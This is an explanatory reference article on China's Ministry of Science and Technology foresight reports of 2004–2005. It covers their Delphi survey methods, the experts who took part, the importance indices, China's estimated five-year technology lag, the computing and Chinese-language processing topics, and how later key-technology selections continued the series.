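# The China Technology Foresight Report Series (中国技术前瞻报告)

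## What are the China Technology Foresight Reports, and who produced them?

The China Technology Foresight Reports (中国技术前瞻报告) are books of survey results about the future of technology in China. Starting in 2002, an institute of China's Ministry of Science and Technology asked experts how important each of several hundred technologies was, how far China lagged behind the leading countries in it, and when it would become a reality. The ministry wanted the answers to help it decide which technologies to fund. The two volumes, published in January 2004 and May 2005, together cover six fields, from information and communications to advanced manufacturing.

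Much of the available information about the volumes comes from secondhand accounts. The fullest is *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006), a review from the Japanese government's science policy institute. *Technology Planning in Major Asian Countries* (Johnston, 2005), written for an Australian government working group, uses an English summary and part of the original data. Members of the survey team also published papers in English.

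### Foresight, the Delphi survey and the 2006 plans

Technology foresight is an organised attempt to judge which future technologies matter, when they may arrive and what to do about them. Its usual purpose, according to a Shanghai newspaper's report on a foresight conference (Wenhui Daily, 2016), is to identify the new technologies and research areas likely to bring the greatest economic, environmental and social benefit. Chinese officials often call the same exercise "technology forecast" (技术预测), so both English terms appear in the project names below.

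Johnston explains why a government would pay for such work. A country can wait until a technology reaches the market, buy it at the seller's price and profit from applying it locally. Or it can invest while the commercial outcome is still uncertain, gain first-hand knowledge of the technology and later sell its own products. Investing early requires early information about which technologies will matter. In a strong market economy, private firms can make most of these investments. An industrialising country has less money and a weaker industrial base, so it has more reason to concentrate its spending on selected technologies.

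The ministry's institute gathered its information with a Delphi survey, in which the organisers put the same questionnaire to many experts at least twice. Before the second round, the experts see the results of the first and can revise their answers, such as when they expect a technology to arrive, or stand by them. The organisers hope that opinions will converge, but the experts can agree and still be wrong. Johnston points out that a Delphi survey is still an opinion survey, and that respondents can mostly answer only the questions put to them. Japan had used the method about every five years since 1971, and Tsujino and Yokoo found that the Chinese questionnaires followed the Japanese model closely, including its question categories and two rounds.

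The timing came from two government plans. In February 2006 the Chinese government announced its medium- and long-term science plan for 2006–2020, and in March the National People's Congress adopted the 11th Five-Year Plan. Tsujino and Yokoo list the science plan's main targets for 2020:

- research and development spending of at least 2.5 percent of GDP;
- a contribution of science and technology to GDP growth of at least 60 percent;
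- dependence on foreign technology of 30 percent or lower;
- fifth place in the world for patents and for citations of scientific papers.

Targets of this kind don't specify which technologies to develop. The State Council's plan, *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要 （2006━2020年）*, lists priority themes by field, including the clean use of coal, seawater desalination, and digital and intelligent design and manufacturing. The survey was meant to help choose the technologies. Tsujino and Yokoo quote its stated purpose, which was to clarify the major technologies for China's social and economic development "for adoption" in the two plans. Gong and Cheng, two members of the survey team, likewise wrote in *China's technology foresight* (2010) that the survey was to help the government draw up and carry out the science plan.

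A report's stated purpose is weaker evidence of its influence on policy than a record of its use. *Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu, 2017), a set of slides by a director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, states that before 2012 China had no systematic and direct arrangement for using foresight to support policy. Mu makes this remark while discussing the Academy's own survey, so it may apply less to a survey the ministry ordered.

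### The volumes

The reference list in Tsujino and Yokoo's review gives three publications. The short names in the first column are for convenience and do not appear on the books.

| Short name | Title in English | Credited author | Publisher and date | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2003 volume | China's Report of Technology Foresight 2003 | Research Group of Technology Forecast and National Key Technology Selection | Scientific and Technical Documents Publishing House (科学技术文献出版社), January 2004 | Information and communications; life science; new materials |
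| The 2004 volume | China's Report of Technology Foresight 2004 | The same research group | The same publisher, May 2005 | Energy; resources and environment; advanced manufacturing |
| The summary | China's Report of Technology Foresight (summary) | National Research Center for Science and Technology for Development | No publisher listed, September 2005 | Not listed; from its date, probably all six |

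The year in each volume's title is the year before it was published, so a citation to "the 2004 report" can mean either book. Tsujino and Yokoo (2006), in *中国における技術予測*, the Japanese original of the review, give the titles of the two volumes in characters but leave the summary's title and author in English, so the summary was probably in English. Johnston had already worked from an "extended English language summary" of both surveys in January 2005, four months before the 2004 volume came out. That may have been an earlier version of the same text, though neither Johnston nor Tsujino and Yokoo connect the two.

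The books leave out some of what the surveys produced. The questionnaire asked about national security, but Tsujino and Yokoo noticed that the published reports omit the results. They also report that the ministry's side put the final selection of nationally important technologies into separate internal documents. Some of that selection did become public. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2004) state in *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* that the team chose 21 national critical technologies from the first three fields, each a cluster of several surveyed topics.

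Whether a third volume exists is uncertain. In autumn 2005 the ministry began to survey three more fields: agriculture, public safety, and population and health. All three match areas named in the 2006–2020 science plan. The surveys seem to have been completed, because Yuan (2022), in *History of S&T Foresight in China*, a presentation from the institute that ran them, counts nine fields and 794 technologies in the whole exercise. The six published fields account for 483 technology topics, which leaves 311 for the other three. Yet no record of a book on those three fields has been found, and in 2010 Gong and Cheng were still describing a survey of six fields and 483 topics. A search of Chinese library catalogues could settle the question, but it would need to distinguish a third volume from a later document with almost the same name, since Mu lists a "China's report of technology foresight"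 among three reports planned for the ministry's next exercise, which began in 2013.

### The ministry's institute and its researchers

The National Research Center for Science and Technology for Development (NRCSTD), an institute under the ministry, carried out the surveys. The research group named on the volumes was a wider body than the NRCSTD, or at least worked with one. Johnston reports that 15 foresight experts and three field groups, each with about 20 experts, chose the topics for the second survey.

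Four NRCSTD researchers, Yang Qiquan, Gong Zhongming, Cheng Jiayu and Wang Ge, wrote the first English-language paper on the results. It appeared in May 2004, four months after the 2003 volume, and covers the same three fields. Gong and Cheng also wrote the 2010 article on all six fields. The four probably belonged to the research group credited in the volumes, but the reference lists name only the group. Wang stayed with the work for a long time. In slides on the 2013 exercise, Mu credits several diagrams to Wang, by then at the renamed institute.

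The new name is the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED). *Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development*, an organisation record on the research-blog archive Rogue Scholar, lists NRCSTD as another name for CASTED and the ministry as its parent. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *China Institute of Scientific and Technological Development Strategy Celebrates Its Establishment* (2008), State Councilor Chen Zhili unveiled the name plate of a new strategy institute on 28 December 2007, and Wan Gang, the science minister, became its president while keeping his ministerial post. The notice uses neither English name, but the institute's name in its title closely translates CASTED's Chinese name, 中国科学技术发展战略研究院. From this I infer that NRCSTD very probably became CASTED at that ceremony.

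The minister's presidency shows how close the institute was to its client. The institute's first listed goal in 2007 was to take part in the top-level design of national science strategy, and CASTED's *Mission and Vision* (2021) still lists foresight and monitoring among its research areas.

### Earlier exercises and the count to five

Tsujino and Yokoo called the 2002 survey the first national-level survey connected with science planning. Chinese accounts trace the practice further back. Mu traces it to the twelve-year science plan of 1956, for which more than a thousand scientists helped select technologies and set priorities using a method that resembled a Delphi survey. Yuan starts with the reform period, when the government turned away from what Yuan calls in the slides "blind and arrogant planning" and became interested in forecasting. Enthusiasts founded the Chinese Society for Futures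 Studies in 1979, and it translated and published many books on the subject.

Yuan then numbers the national exercises:

| Number | Years | Scope | Plan it was to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1980s | Priority areas of science and technology | Seventh science plan |
| Second | 1992–1995 | 4 fields, 61 technologies | Ninth Five-Year Plan |
| Third | 1997–1999 | 10 fields, 220 technologies | Tenth Five-Year Plan |
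| Fourth | 2003–2005 | 9 fields, 794 technologies | 11th Five-Year Plan and the 2006–2020 science plan |
| Fifth | 2013–2015 | 14 fields | 13th Five-Year Plan |

Yuan is vaguest about the first entry, listing only "Foresight Agency". This was apparently a forecasting bureau under the State Science and Technology Commission, which later became the ministry. The commission gathered experts to forecast priority areas. One of its studies, "Forecasting of China's Science and Technology in 2000", described the country's likely scientific strength, needs and institutions at the end of the century.

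In the 1990s the emphasis moved to choosing particular technologies. The 1992–1995 exercise was called National Key Technology Selection. A key technology here is one that the selectors choose as a national priority, usually through expert panels. The 1997–1999 exercise was a forecast of "national key domains". The name of the research group behind the 2003 and 2004 volumes includes both tasks, "Technology Forecast" and "National Key Technology Selection". Neither Yuan nor Mu names a published report from either exercise, and it is unclear from the slides whether the forecast for the year 2000 came out as a book.

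Given these forerunners, Tsujino and Yokoo's "first" is hard to accept as it stands. They may have meant the first national Delphi survey designed around a specific plan, but they do not say so.

The two foresight volumes therefore belong to the fourth exercise, which is why the ministry's 2013 survey is called the fifth. *10年后，科技与你这样相遇* (Chen, 2016), a Chinese science newspaper's report on the survey's results, already used the phrase "fifth national technology forecast". This numbering depends on counting the loosely documented work of the 1980s, whereas Mu's table of national exercises begins in 1992 and shows only four by the ministry up to 2015. It also depends on treating the surveys behind the 2003 volume, the 2004 volume and the three remaining fields as a single exercise, although Johnston described the first two as separate projects.

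According to Wenhui Daily, Wang Hongguang of CASTED said in 2016 that the fifth forecast had started from 2,087 candidate technologies, 2.6 times as many as the fourth. That implies about 800 for the fourth, close to Yuan's 794 and far from the 483 topics in the two volumes. CASTED evidently counts the three later fields as part of the fourth forecast. Because both figures come from CASTED, they show how it counts topics but do not independently confirm what it surveyed.

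The same reading explains most of the conflicting dates in the literature. Mu gives 2002–2003 for a ministry project on "high and emerging technology", which matches the three high-tech fields of the first survey. *National technology roadmapping of China* (2010), an article on the roadmap that the ministry compiled in 2007, dates the foresight work to 2003–2006, a period that includes the addition of fields in autumn 2005. The reading does not explain why Yuan's starting date of 2003 is a year later than the one given by Tsujino and Yokoo and by Johnston.

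### The Academy's similarly named books

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research organisation that reports directly to the State Council rather than the ministry, ran its own Delphi survey in the same years. Its Institute of Policy and Management surveyed four fields from 2003 to 2005, and then four more. The Academy's survey had its own topics and experts, and its results are not interchangeable with the ministry's.

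The ministry's series is easy to confuse with four similarly titled books that don't belong to it. CASISD, the successor to the Academy's institute, lists them in its *专题研究报告* (2015): a *Technology Foresight Report 2005*, a *Technology Foresight Report 2008*, and two volumes called *Technology Foresight for Future 20 Years in China*, the second a continuation of the first. The 2005 report is the easiest to mistake for part of the series because it came out in July 2005, two months after the ministry's 2004 volume. It consists largely of essays by specialists on 44 technologies. The Delphi results are in the first "Future 20 Years" book, published in January 2006.

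The ministry's volumes and the Academy's books are easier to tell apart by their Chinese titles, because translators render two different words as "foresight". The ministry uses 前瞻 (*qianzhan*, "looking ahead") and the Academy uses 预见 (*yujian*, "foreseeing"). Science Press published the Academy's 2005 report and the first "Future 20 Years" volume, while Scientific and Technical Documents Publishing House published the ministry's two volumes.

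## How did the surveys turn expert opinion into priorities?

The ministry's institute worked in three stages. Its researchers studied what China's economy and society would need and listed technology topics. Experts then rated the topics in two Delphi rounds. Finally, expert panels used the ratings to choose key technologies, and the researchers wrote the reports. The institute followed these stages for the three fields in the 2003 volume, and again between June 2004 and May 2005 for the three in the 2004 volume. The most detailed account is a Taiwanese master's thesis, *Designing Taiwanese Technology Foresight Operation Process based on the Technology Foresight Experience* (Wu, 2007), which draws on both volumes.

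### From national needs to technology topics

An overall group of about 20 people, including the head of each field group, directed the work. The Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences organised a separate group to study economic and social needs. According to Tsujino and Yokoo, the researchers examined these needs from ten perspectives, including agriculture, urbanisation, pressure from international trade, the energy mix and national security.

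The field groups used questionnaires and expert meetings to collect proposals, which they checked against the needs analysis. Wu counts more than 40 meetings for the first three fields alone, with a combined attendance of 1,000. The groups ended up with 222 topics for the first survey and 261 for the second.

| Field | Sub-domains | Topics | Forecast period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 6 | 75 | 10 years |
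| Biotechnology and life science | 4 | 83 | 10 years |
| New materials | 4 | 64 | 10 years |
| Energy | 9 | 83 | 15 years |
| Resources and environment | 6 | 100 | 15 years |
| Advanced manufacturing | 13 | 78 | 15 years |
| Total | 42 | 483 | |

The organisers looked further ahead in the second survey because technologies for energy and natural resources change slowly. According to Wu, the first survey covered 2005–2015 and the second covered 2005–2020.

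The field groups strongly influenced the outcome. Each had about 10 members in the first survey and 15 to 20 in the second. They proposed the topics, drafted the questionnaire to a common standard, recommended the experts who would answer it and later chose the key technologies in their field. The overall group approved the lists of topics and experts, but a technology that a field group overlooked had little chance of entering the survey. In the first round of the second survey, respondents also answered broader questions, such as which technologies would be vital to solving China's energy problems. Their answers don't seem to have added any topics, since the number stayed at 261. In South Korea's first national survey, by contrast, the organisers added 47 topics between the rounds.

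For the second survey, the organisers also had a note of 500 to 800 characters on each topic, describing the technology's main parameters, its state in China and abroad, and why China needed to develop it. Wu says the notes were meant to make the topics easier to understand. If the respondents saw them, they read an argument for developing each technology just before rating its importance.

### The questionnaire and the indices

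The questionnaire had 17 items for each topic. Neither Wu nor Tsujino and Yokoo print the whole list, but between them they identify most of it:

- how familiar the respondent was with the topic;
- how important the technology was to China;
- China's research level and research base;
- when the technology would reach industrial use;
- the prospects for obtaining intellectual property rights, the outlook for industrial use and its cost;
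- the effects on high-tech industry, existing industry, international competitiveness, and the environment and use of resources;
- national security;
- how China should obtain the technology (its own research, joint development or import) and what the government should do.

The researchers turned the survey answers into indices to rank the topics. Yang and colleagues name three basic indices. The importance index ("Iindex") summarises how important respondents thought a topic was for China. The high-tech-industry index ("Hindex") summarises how much they expected it to help high-tech industries, and the traditional-industry index ("Tindex") does the same for existing industries. The researchers also built composite indices, including one for economic effects ("Ecoindex"). Tsujino and Yokoo report that it combined the answers on industrial outlook, industrial cost and international competitiveness.

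Neither they nor Wu gives the formulas. The separate survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences weighted answers by respondents' level of expertise. The ministry's researchers may have done the same, since they asked about familiarity. In an invented example, 20 specialists give a topic an average of 90 points out of 100 and 80 other respondents give it an average of 60. The plain average is 66, but it rises to about 73 if each specialist's answer counts three times.

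The actual differences between fields were about that size. According to Wu, the average importance index was 69.2 for energy, 70.9 for resources and environment, 72.8 for advanced manufacturing, 73.4 for new materials, 74.7 for life science and 75.4 for information and communications. Each field had its own respondents, and some groups may have scored more generously than others. The order of the fields is therefore weak evidence that one mattered more to China than another.

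Yang and colleagues also compared the indices and found a significant correlation between a topic's expected help to traditional industry and its expected economic effect, but they report no such correlation for high-tech industry. In Tsujino and Yokoo's account, topics with a strong high-tech effect could score high or low on economic benefit. The Chinese researchers concluded that the economy would depend on existing industries for another 5 to 10 years, so innovation in those industries had to speed up. This is a useful warning against funding only fashionable fields, but both indices come from the same respondents, and someone who likes a technology may score it well on every question, whatever its actual economic return.

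### Who answered, and how far they agreed

The published participation figures look inconsistent, partly because they cover different sets of fields. For the first survey, Yang and colleagues report more than 1,300 invited experts and a second-round response rate of 46.8 percent, or about 610 people, which agrees with Wu's figure of more than 600. For the second survey, Wu gives 488 respondents in the first round and 475 in the second. Together, the two surveys had about 1,080 second-round respondents, close to the "about 1000" that Gong and Cheng report.

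Tsujino and Yokoo's total of 929 for the six fields is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Subtracting the 475 leaves only 454 for the first three fields, and their range of 130 to 180 respondents per field allows at most 540. Wu's 600 may include people who answered only the first round, but that would not explain the 46.8 percent that Yang and colleagues give for the second round.

*National technology roadmapping of China* has a larger figure, 1,400 experts, because it covers nine fields. If the three later fields also had 130 to 180 respondents each, adding them to the lower count of 929 for the first six fields gives roughly 1,320 to 1,470. The figure of 1,400 therefore fits the lower count better than the higher one.

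Experts who rate their own speciality have a conflict of interest, since a high score may bring it research money. In the second survey, 34 percent of the respondents worked at universities, 32 percent in companies, 27 percent in research institutes and only 3 percent in government administration. But the average topic drew 107 answers in the second round, from about 160 respondents per field, so a typical respondent must have rated around two-thirds of their field's topics, far more than one person's speciality. This diluted the specialists' self-interest, but it also meant that many ratings came from people who knew the topic less well. Giving specialists more weight would make the ratings better informed, but would also give self-interest more influence.

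In the second survey, the number of respondents barely fell between rounds, so few dissenters can have dropped out. Some experts may still have moved towards the majority without learning anything new. None of the accounts shows how widely the answers varied in either round, and an average can hide a sharp split. In another invented example, a topic that every expert scores at 70 has the same average as one that half the experts score at 100 and half at 40. A government might want to back the second topic as a gamble, or look into the dispute before spending anything.

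### About five years behind

The respondents placed China about five years behind the leading countries on 423 of the 483 topics, or 88 percent. Wu gives the breakdown by field:

| Field | China ahead | Level with the leaders | About 5 years behind | 6–10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 1 | 5 | 66 | 3 |
| Biotechnology and life science | 0 | 7 | 76 | 0 |
| New materials | 0 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
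| Energy | 0 | 2 | 81 | 0 |
| Resources and environment | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 0 | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| Total | 1 | 20 | 423 | 39 |

Advanced manufacturing was furthest behind. A third of its topics were in the 6–10 year category, and they made up two-thirds of all the topics in that category. China was level with the leaders on topics including the genetic engineering of plants, shape-memory materials and the development of river basins for hydropower. Wu puts China ahead on only one topic, Chinese-language information processing, which Tsujino and Yokoo's review lists as level.

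"Five years" was probably an answer category on the questionnaire, not a measurement. It was also too broad to help much in choosing between topics, since 99 of the 100 topics in resources and environment fell into it. A single rating could also cover very uneven abilities. Tsujino and Yokoo note that the experts thought China matched the leaders in making nanomaterials but was well behind in applying them to integrated circuits.

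These are self-assessments, and the respondents could have been too modest or too proud. The Academy's separate survey also found China behind. On its scale, 0.5 meant close to world level and 1.0 meant leading the world. China's best score in any of the four fields was 0.60, while the top country in each field scored at least 0.7. The agreement between the surveys makes a general lag more believable, though it doesn't confirm the five-year figure.

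The ministry's respondents also said how China should develop the technologies. According to the Japanese original of Tsujino and Yokoo's review, respondents preferred China's own research for about 60 percent of all topics and 70 percent of those in new materials. They preferred joint research for about half of the life science topics and 60 percent of those in information and communications.

### Choosing the key technologies

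Wu describes the final selection in the second survey as a two-step process. First, each field ranked its topics by the composite indices, and a panel of experts discussed those at the top and chose the field's key technologies. The panel could reject a topic despite its high ranking. The overall group then drew up a national list with the help of expert reviews and special studies. It looked especially for technologies that appeared in several fields, perhaps as a research problem in one and an application in another.

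The project was to end with a report on each national key technology, covering trends abroad, China's position, technical targets and expected dates. The researchers were to use patents and scientific papers as well as expert judgement, but this outside evidence would come in only after the Delphi ratings had narrowed the field. In *Application of Big Data Analysis Methods for Technology Foresight* (2016), Liu, Zhou and Liao later argued for using big data analysis in this kind of work.

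Outsiders cannot fully retrace the selection without the national security answers and the internal selection documents. A technology with a modest published ranking could have been selected for security reasons, and readers would have no way to tell. Even for the 21 published clusters, the missing answers make it hard to judge how closely the panels followed the rankings.

Other results missing from the two volumes may have come out later. *Research Priorities and Priority-setting in China* (Liu 2009), a study for Sweden's innovation agency, lists three more reports in the series, for 2003–2005 and 2005–2006 (both published in 2006) and for 2006–2007 (published in 2008). Wu also lists a 2005–2006 report, as the product of a third survey, but could not obtain its data. The series therefore probably has more than two volumes. One of the later ones may cover the three fields that the ministry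 added in autumn 2005, but Liu does not describe what these volumes contain. Tsujino and Yokoo's review first appeared in March 2006, probably too early to include them.

The surveys' importance ratings may matter more than the accuracy of their dates, because the ministry mainly wanted to know which technologies to fund. A technology can deserve money even if the experts misjudge its arrival by several years. The official aims in Wu's account support this view. Besides serving the science plan, the survey was meant to identify groups of strategically important technologies and inform the public about technological trends. However, self-interest is more likely to distort the importance ratings than the experts' other answers.

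There is some evidence that the planners used the results. One of Liu's interviewees said the 2003 volume went to the leaders of the strategic studies for the science plan, and that the plan's priority areas were "quite consistent" with it. President Hu Jintao also mentioned technology foresight in a 2004 speech to China's leading scientists and engineers. Liu concludes that foresight affected priority-setting. That is plausible, but the survey team and the planners were studying the same national needs and could have reached similar lists independently.

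An interviewee also told Liu that the plan's priorities resulted from "bargaining". One example is ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, which was reportedly a candidate for the plan's list of major engineering projects. According to the physicist He Zuoxiu, the government dropped it from the list after he and about 40 other members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to object to its cost and doubtful practical use. China joined ITER in 2006 anyway, with a planned investment of 10 billion yuan, about as much as a project on the list would have received.

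## What did the reports say about computing and intelligent technologies?

The 2003 volume covers computing under information and communications, a field of 75 topics in six sub-domains: computers, computer networks and information security, communications, software, integrated circuits, and video and audio. The field accounted for 26 of the 100 topics that respondents rated most important, more than any other field. Artificial intelligence (AI) had no sub-domain of its own. The nearest topic was Chinese-language information processing, which respondents considered one of China's strongest technologies.

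### Security, supercomputers and chips

Johnston lists the 17 topics that scored above 90 out of 100 for importance. Ten of them came from this field:

| Topic | Importance index | Research capacity in China |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 97.3 | Among the strongest |
| Network security | 96.5 | Not listed |
| Supercomputer system design | 95.4 | Among the strongest |
| Next-generation network architecture | 93.9 | Not listed |
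| Chinese-language information processing | 93.5 | Among the strongest |
| Operating system for networked computing | 92.9 | Among the strongest |
| New and widely used integrated circuits | 92.4 | Not listed |
| 64-bit general-purpose processors | 92.3 | Particularly weak |
| Embedded microprocessors | 92.0 | Not listed |
| System-on-chip design | 90.8 | Not listed |

The questionnaire left "importance" undefined, so respondents could weigh profit, security and scientific value as they liked. Topics ranked differently on the index of economic effects, where metropolitan networks, broadband access and software for managing companies scored highest within the field. Only four of the field's ten most economically promising topics were also among the 100 most important. Respondents seem to have valued security technology, supercomputers and processors for strategic reasons as well as for likely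 earnings, but confirming this would require the unpublished answers on national security.

Research capacity was a separate question from the gap with other countries, so a topic could have one of the better research bases in China and still lag behind foreign work. Information security and supercomputer design could therefore count as Chinese strengths, even though Tsujino and Yokoo report that computers, software and security were about five years behind the leaders.

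Chips were the weak point. The English version of Tsujino and Yokoo's review puts research on integrated circuits "even further behind" than computers and software, but the Japanese original says only that China's capability was still low, so the English may overstate what the volume said. The English wording does fit Johnston's list of weak technologies, which includes 64-bit processors. Respondents also strongly favoured working with foreign partners on systems-on-chip, which combine the main parts of a computer on one piece of silicon. Yet they named 64-bit processors among the technologies with the best export prospects, perhaps because they were imagining sales after China had caught up.

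Respondents placed six topics level with the leading countries:

- Chinese-language information processing (ahead of the leaders, in Johnston's account);
- regional networks;
- broadband connections;
- TD-SCDMA, a third-generation (3G) mobile standard developed in China;
- DVD technology based on internet protocols;
- the industrial production of high-density video discs.

The volume also names four breakthroughs that China was likely to achieve within ten years: next-generation mobile communications, next-generation network systems, "nanochip" technology and Chinese-language information processing. Next-generation mobile communications also appears in a second list, of technologies likely to grow into large industries, along with systems-on-chip, organic light-emitting displays, digital communications, and data compression and coding.

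Both lists reflect a country still building its basic electronics industry. Johnston found a similar emphasis on semiconductors and software in India's forecasts. Experts in Japan and South Korea saw these as mature technologies and focused more on new uses, such as medical diagnosis. They could also describe future technologies in more detail, which Johnston attributed to longer experience with industry and foresight.

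### Chinese-language information processing as a forecast of AI

Johnston, along with Tsujino and Yokoo, names about 20 of the field's 75 topics, and none of them is explicitly about AI. The closest match in Johnston's rankings from other fields is "new intelligent sensor technology", an advanced manufacturing topic that came sixth overall for economic benefit. An AI topic could still be among the other 55 or so, perhaps under computers or software. It could even be one of the field's 26 most important topics, since Johnston gives scores for only ten of those, but it did not score above 90.

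Chinese-language information processing is the best substitute because it required computers to handle speech and meaning, though it also included more basic work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2003) explain in *Deeper Chinese information processing of open software and its application* that English words are built from 26 letters, which all software can process. Chinese characters are built from components and strokes, and almost no software could process these. Even typing was a research problem, because a keyboard has far fewer keys than Chinese has characters.

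Neither account gives the survey's definition of the topic, but publications from the same year show what researchers meant by the term. The third issue of 2003 in Oriprobe's *Journal of Chinese Information Processing* (2003) includes a method for entering characters by groups of strokes, a comparison of sound models for Mandarin, and work on making synthetic speech follow Mandarin tones. *Publications*, a list from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, adds 2003 papers on statistical machine translation, name recognition, news topic tracking, and a program that answered questions about how people were related.

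One of the institute's programs, ICTCLAS, divided Chinese text into words, a step that search, translation and question answering all depend on. This is harder than in English because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The phrase 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life", and its first word is 研究, "to study". A program that takes the first three characters as one word gets 研究生, "graduate student", and the rest of the phrase no longer makes sense. To choose correctly, the program needs information about which words are likely to follow one another.

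Much of this work would now count as AI, but Chinese computer scientists did not treat Chinese-language processing and AI as equivalent. The China Computer Federation's *计算机科学技术发展战略研究*, an undated outlook that appears to be from the 1990s, predicts advances in AI and neural networks in one passage and in Chinese-language processing in another. The survey topic therefore covers one application of AI but omits much of the field, including machine vision, robotics and general machine-learning methods.

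The high rating is also weak evidence of China's ability in AI as a whole. Chinese researchers had the most reason to work on their own language and the most speakers to test their programs on, while laboratories elsewhere probably gave it less attention. China could have matched or led other countries in processing Chinese text and speech while being well behind in the underlying methods.

### The Academy's survey

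The Chinese Academy of Sciences treated AI more directly in its separate survey, which divided information, communications and electronics into 12 sub-areas with 150 topics. One sub-area was "man-machine and artificial intelligence technology".

A topic's level score is the average of the answers, counting "leads the world" as 1, "close to world level" as 0.5 and "trails" as 0. If 10 percent of respondents answer "leads", 40 percent "close" and 50 percent "trails", the score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.30.

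China's highest score in the field was 0.31, for networks using IPv6, the newer addressing system for the internet. If the score is an unweighted average, at least 38 percent of respondents must have said that China trailed even in this topic. The experts ranked the United States first in all 150 topics, tied with Japan in one, semiconductor white lighting.

Tsujino and Yokoo matched the 44 essay subjects in the Academy's 2005 report to the survey results, including the following:

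| Technology | Expected date | China's level score | Importance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband access | 2010 | 0.27 | 50 |
| IPv6 networks | 2013 | 0.31 | 43 |
| Fourth-generation mobile | 2015 | 0.28 | 23 |
| Grid computing | 2015 | 0.22 | 31 |
| Speech technology | 2016 | Not given | 100 or lower |
| Microprocessors at a trillion operations per second | 2017 | 0.05 | 41 |
| Defence of large networks against attack | 2018 | 0.14 | 26 |
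| Chip processing at 10 nanometres | 2020 | 0.07 | 9 |
| Brain-like AI | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |

These results resemble the ministry's, with networks and mobile communications strongest and chips weakest. But the surveys differ on broadband. The ministry's respondents placed China level with the leaders, whereas a score of 0.27 means that at least 46 percent of the Academy's respondents thought China trailed. The topics may have described different generations of broadband, or the Academy's experts may have been harsher judges. In either case, a "level" rating in the 2003 volume is not conclusive evidence of China's position.

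Speech technology is the only one of the 44 essay subjects that comes from the AI sub-area. Its full title in the English review is "Speech technology in knowledge acquisition and information interaction", while the Japanese original calls it language technology for knowledge acquisition. The 2016 date could therefore refer to more than speech recognition, although the essay's author, Yan Yonghong, worked at the Academy's Institute of Acoustics. The topic's low importance rank suggests that the experts did not see it as urgent.

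Luo Yuejia of the Academy's Institute of Psychology wrote the essay on brain-like AI, which the Academy filed under cognitive and behavioural science, in the biology field. No Delphi survey respondents rated this technology, so any forecast in the essay was Luo's own view. The Academy's first "Future 20 Years" book lists all 409 topics in an appendix, including the rest of the AI sub-area. *Technology foresight towards 2020 in China* (Mu, Ren and colleagues, 2008) presents the main results on information technology in English.

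### How the ten-year expectations turned out

The comparison below is this reference's own and uses four technologies from the ministry's survey. The expected breakthroughs included mobile communications and Chinese-language processing but not supercomputers or processors, although the latter two ranked near the top for importance. Johnston reports that respondents expected most topics in the field to be realised by 2012. The survey's ten-year period ended in 2015 at the latest.

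**Mobile communications.** China's industry ministry issued the first 4G licences on 4 December 2013, within the ten years and about two years before the date in the Academy's survey. 4G was still a research goal in 2008, when a guide for applicants to a national research project, *新一代宽带无线移动通信网*, particularly emphasised developing and industrialising IMT-Advanced, the international specification for 4G. The expectation was easy to meet, because "next-generation" could also have meant 3G, which China licensed in January 2009.

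**Supercomputers.** China Daily (2004) listed the Dawning 4000L, which could perform 3 trillion operations per second, among the previous year's scientific achievements. In November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A ranked first in the TOP500, the main international ranking of supercomputers. Chen, who also reported the ministry's newer forecasts for computing and robotics, wrote that by 2016 the top machine was China's Sunway TaihuLight. It was the first in the world to exceed 100 quadrillion operations per second, more than 30,000 times the speed of the Dawning machine. The respondents were right that system design was a strength. Sunway TaihuLight also used Chinese processors, while Tianhe-1A had depended on American ones.

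**Processors.** The expectation for high-performance processors was met only in part. China could design a 64-bit processor well before 2012, as the Institute of Computing Technology showed with the Godson-2 in 2005. But the survey topic also covered manufacturing high-performance processors, which has proved much harder. Wu Hequan, Yu Xiaohui and colleagues (2026), in *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望*, a review of the industry from 2015 to 2025, still list advanced chip production as a weakness and say that China depends on others for high-end software. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders say AI demand is straining equipment*, Lee Haiming, an executive at a state-owned chip foundry, estimates that China is five to ten years behind in chips for cars and data centres. This is a single estimate, but the gap is no smaller than the one respondents saw in 2003.

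**Chinese-language processing.** In December 2015 researchers at Baidu, a Chinese search company, published *Deep Speech 2*, which describes a speech recognition system that transcribed short Mandarin voice queries about as accurately as people did. The timing was good, since this was close to the end of the ministry's period and to the Academy's date of 2016. The system was a neural network that learned from thousands of hours of recordings, and the same design also worked for English. But the advance came from a general method of machine learning, a subject missing from the known topics of the 2003 volume.

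"Nanochip technology" is too vague to check in the same way. If one of the other expectations came true, that is also only limited evidence of foresight, because the survey was meant to steer public money towards the technologies respondents favoured. The 2008 mobile project, for example, offered central government funds and required applicants to find matching money and state how many patents they expected to file. Some of these technologies may have arrived on time partly because the government paid for them. Respondents also considered chips very important, but the gap in chips has lasted for more than twenty years.

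## How did later key-technology selections continue the series?

In 2007, the ministry drew on its earlier survey results to compile China's first national technology roadmap. It then commissioned a fifth national forecast, which began in 2013, and a sixth, which began in 2018, each to inform a Five-Year Plan. The fifth was far larger than its predecessors but still used a Delphi survey, with expert panels making the final choice.

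### The 2007 roadmap

The roadmap showed what the country would use each technology for, which a high rating from experts does not. *National technology roadmapping of China* describes the roadmap as a chain from national needs to strategic tasks, key technologies and development priorities. The compilers began with the ministry's nine-field Delphi survey, analysed each candidate technology's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and selected 90. Expert panels settled on five national needs and 30 strategic tasks so that the compilers could connect each technology to a purpose. For each of the 90, the compilers also recorded China's research base, its gap with advanced countries and how long the technology might take to arrive.

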